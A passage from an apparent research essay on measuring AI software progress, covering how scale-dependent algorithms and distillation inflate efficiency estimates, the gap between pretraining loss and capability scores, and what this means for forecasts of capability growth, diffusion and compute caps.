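Forethought reports the paper's estimate that compute efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 3.5-fold per year, as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the estimated rise would have been only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold per year, and most of it would still have come from the transformer.

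These figures rely on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. The paper may also understate its case, because it treats the mixture-of-experts design as a constant 2-fold gain. Other researchers have estimated gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with scale.

Growing compute can't explain everything, though. Ho points out that models improved a great deal in the year before his review, while training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily. He concludes that data and scale both matter, but isn't sure that the numbers support either explanation.

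The question matters most for forecasts of what will happen once AI systems do the research themselves. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, which makes the AI better at improving it, without any growth in computing hardware. In many models, whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

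and the loop speeds up if r is above 1. If much of the past growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, the top of this fraction is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. The fair test for a world with fixed compute is to run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller run, the gain is 2.5-fold, and r falls by about a quarter.

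The correction is modest because training runs grew only 3-fold between the two measurements. It would be far larger for a method discovered at 10²² FLOP and measured at 10²⁵. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the inflation low, and asks them to publish the data needed to check. If they do measure that often, this is a good defence of their internal figures, but a weaker one of published estimates that span a decade, because compute grew enormously over that time.

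Davidson's fair test would also have to hold the teacher model fixed. If the 2026 methods include training on a 2026 model's outputs, the company running them with 2025's compute would still have a teacher that didn't exist in 2025. Part of the 2.5-fold gain would then be a catch-up gain, which can't drive a feedback loop at the frontier.

Scale-dependence also matters for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. Forethought argues that the cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, because software improves more slowly when runs can't grow. Distillation weakens that argument, since a developer who stays under the cap could still train a student model on the outputs of any stronger model that existed before the agreement.

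### Loss and capability come apart

All these estimates depend on how one measures capability. In late 2026, two leading companies published figures that show how much the choice of measure matters.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's graph labels the loss "log-perplexity", which is the same quantity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

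Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

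The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The frontier's effective compute grew faster than ever when measured by this index, even though OpenAI's hardly grew between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 when measured by loss.

When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, he showed that OpenAI's models, like the three Claude Sonnet versions, can have equal loss and unequal ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for OpenAI's models, which use Anthropic's internal version of the index:

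| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127, 142.5, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced most of the capability gains among models with equal loss. These gains largely advanced the frontier, as with o1, which had no stronger reasoning model to learn from when it came out. A forecaster who excluded every gain that doesn't appear in the loss would therefore exclude far too much.

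OpenAI's curve could exaggerate the flat period. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would hide some improvement.

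The recent acceleration is just as hard to interpret, because a graph of loss against time doesn't separate better software from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely separate the two.

Loss and capability have also sometimes moved together. Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

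*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated how much progress open-weight models make without any improvement in loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after all the models had finished training. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss.

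At a fixed base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year. This was 52% as fast (95% range 35% to 75%) as the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points per year over the same period. The choice of code, web pages or other text for measuring loss made little difference, which partly addresses the concern about OpenAI's use of code.

Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, and distillation is a good reason to doubt it. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces raises a model's score without changing its base model's loss, as it did for R1's students. Developers of open models can often train on traces from a stronger closed model, so some of the 6.9 points may be catch-up gains. Companies at the frontier have to achieve those gains through reinforcement learning or other methods that don't need a stronger teacher.

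### What forecasters should change

The next jump at the frontier may be smaller than a sum of orders of magnitude suggests, but how much smaller depends on how the forecaster estimated the value of each order of magnitude. Suppose the best models gain 12 points per year on some index. A forecaster who thinks effective compute grows 40-fold per year, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, will calculate that each order of magnitude is worth 7.5 points. One who leaves out catch-up gains and uses 13-fold, or 1.12 orders of magnitude, will get 10.7 points. If the trend continues, both will predict a gain of 36 points in three years, because each uses the same growth rate to interpret past gains and project future ones.

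If a forecaster mixes the two, multiplying the 10.7 points per order of magnitude from clean scaling experiments by the full 4.8 orders of magnitude, they will predict 51 points instead of 36. This is an easy mistake because estimates of software progress often come from the models that reach a given score with the least compute, while estimates of the effect of compute come from controlled experiments without teacher models.

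Forecasts of how a skill spreads should include catch-up gains, because the people who copy a skill have a stronger model to learn from. If a skill first takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed falls to 10²³ FLOP in three years if it shrinks 10-fold per year, but takes almost six years to do so at 3.3-fold per year. At $2 per processor-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cost falls from about $140 million to $140,000. Skills that fine-tuning can transfer to an existing base model may spread in less than three years. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model was only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026.

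A single rate of software progress therefore tends to be wrong for both purposes. If it includes catch-up gains, it overstates how fast new capabilities will appear, and if it excludes them, it overstates how long anyone preparing defences will have between the first model with a dangerous skill and the first cheap model with that skill.

Leading companies also have stronger models to learn from, in their own unreleased ones. Anthropic's three internal models could all serve as teachers, and Claude Opus 4.8 may already have had such a teacher, if Nesov's guess in the discussion that backslashN started is right. Catch-up gains then also improve the best publicly available models, so a forecast of what companies will release should include some of those gains.

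But distillation can bring a released model only about as far as the company's best internal one. If the internal frontier advances 13-fold per year in effective compute, the released frontier can't keep advancing 40-fold per year for long. It can jump once, when the company starts to distil its best models into its products, but after that it can advance only as fast as the internal models do.

Distillation may still speed up progress on the teacher models indirectly. A small student can attempt problems many times with little compute, and a company can train its next large model on the correct solutions. Serving customers with models that need less compute also leaves more processors free for research. In this example, 40-fold is too high for the frontier, but 13-fold is probably too low, because a calculation that only removes catch-up gains leaves out both effects.
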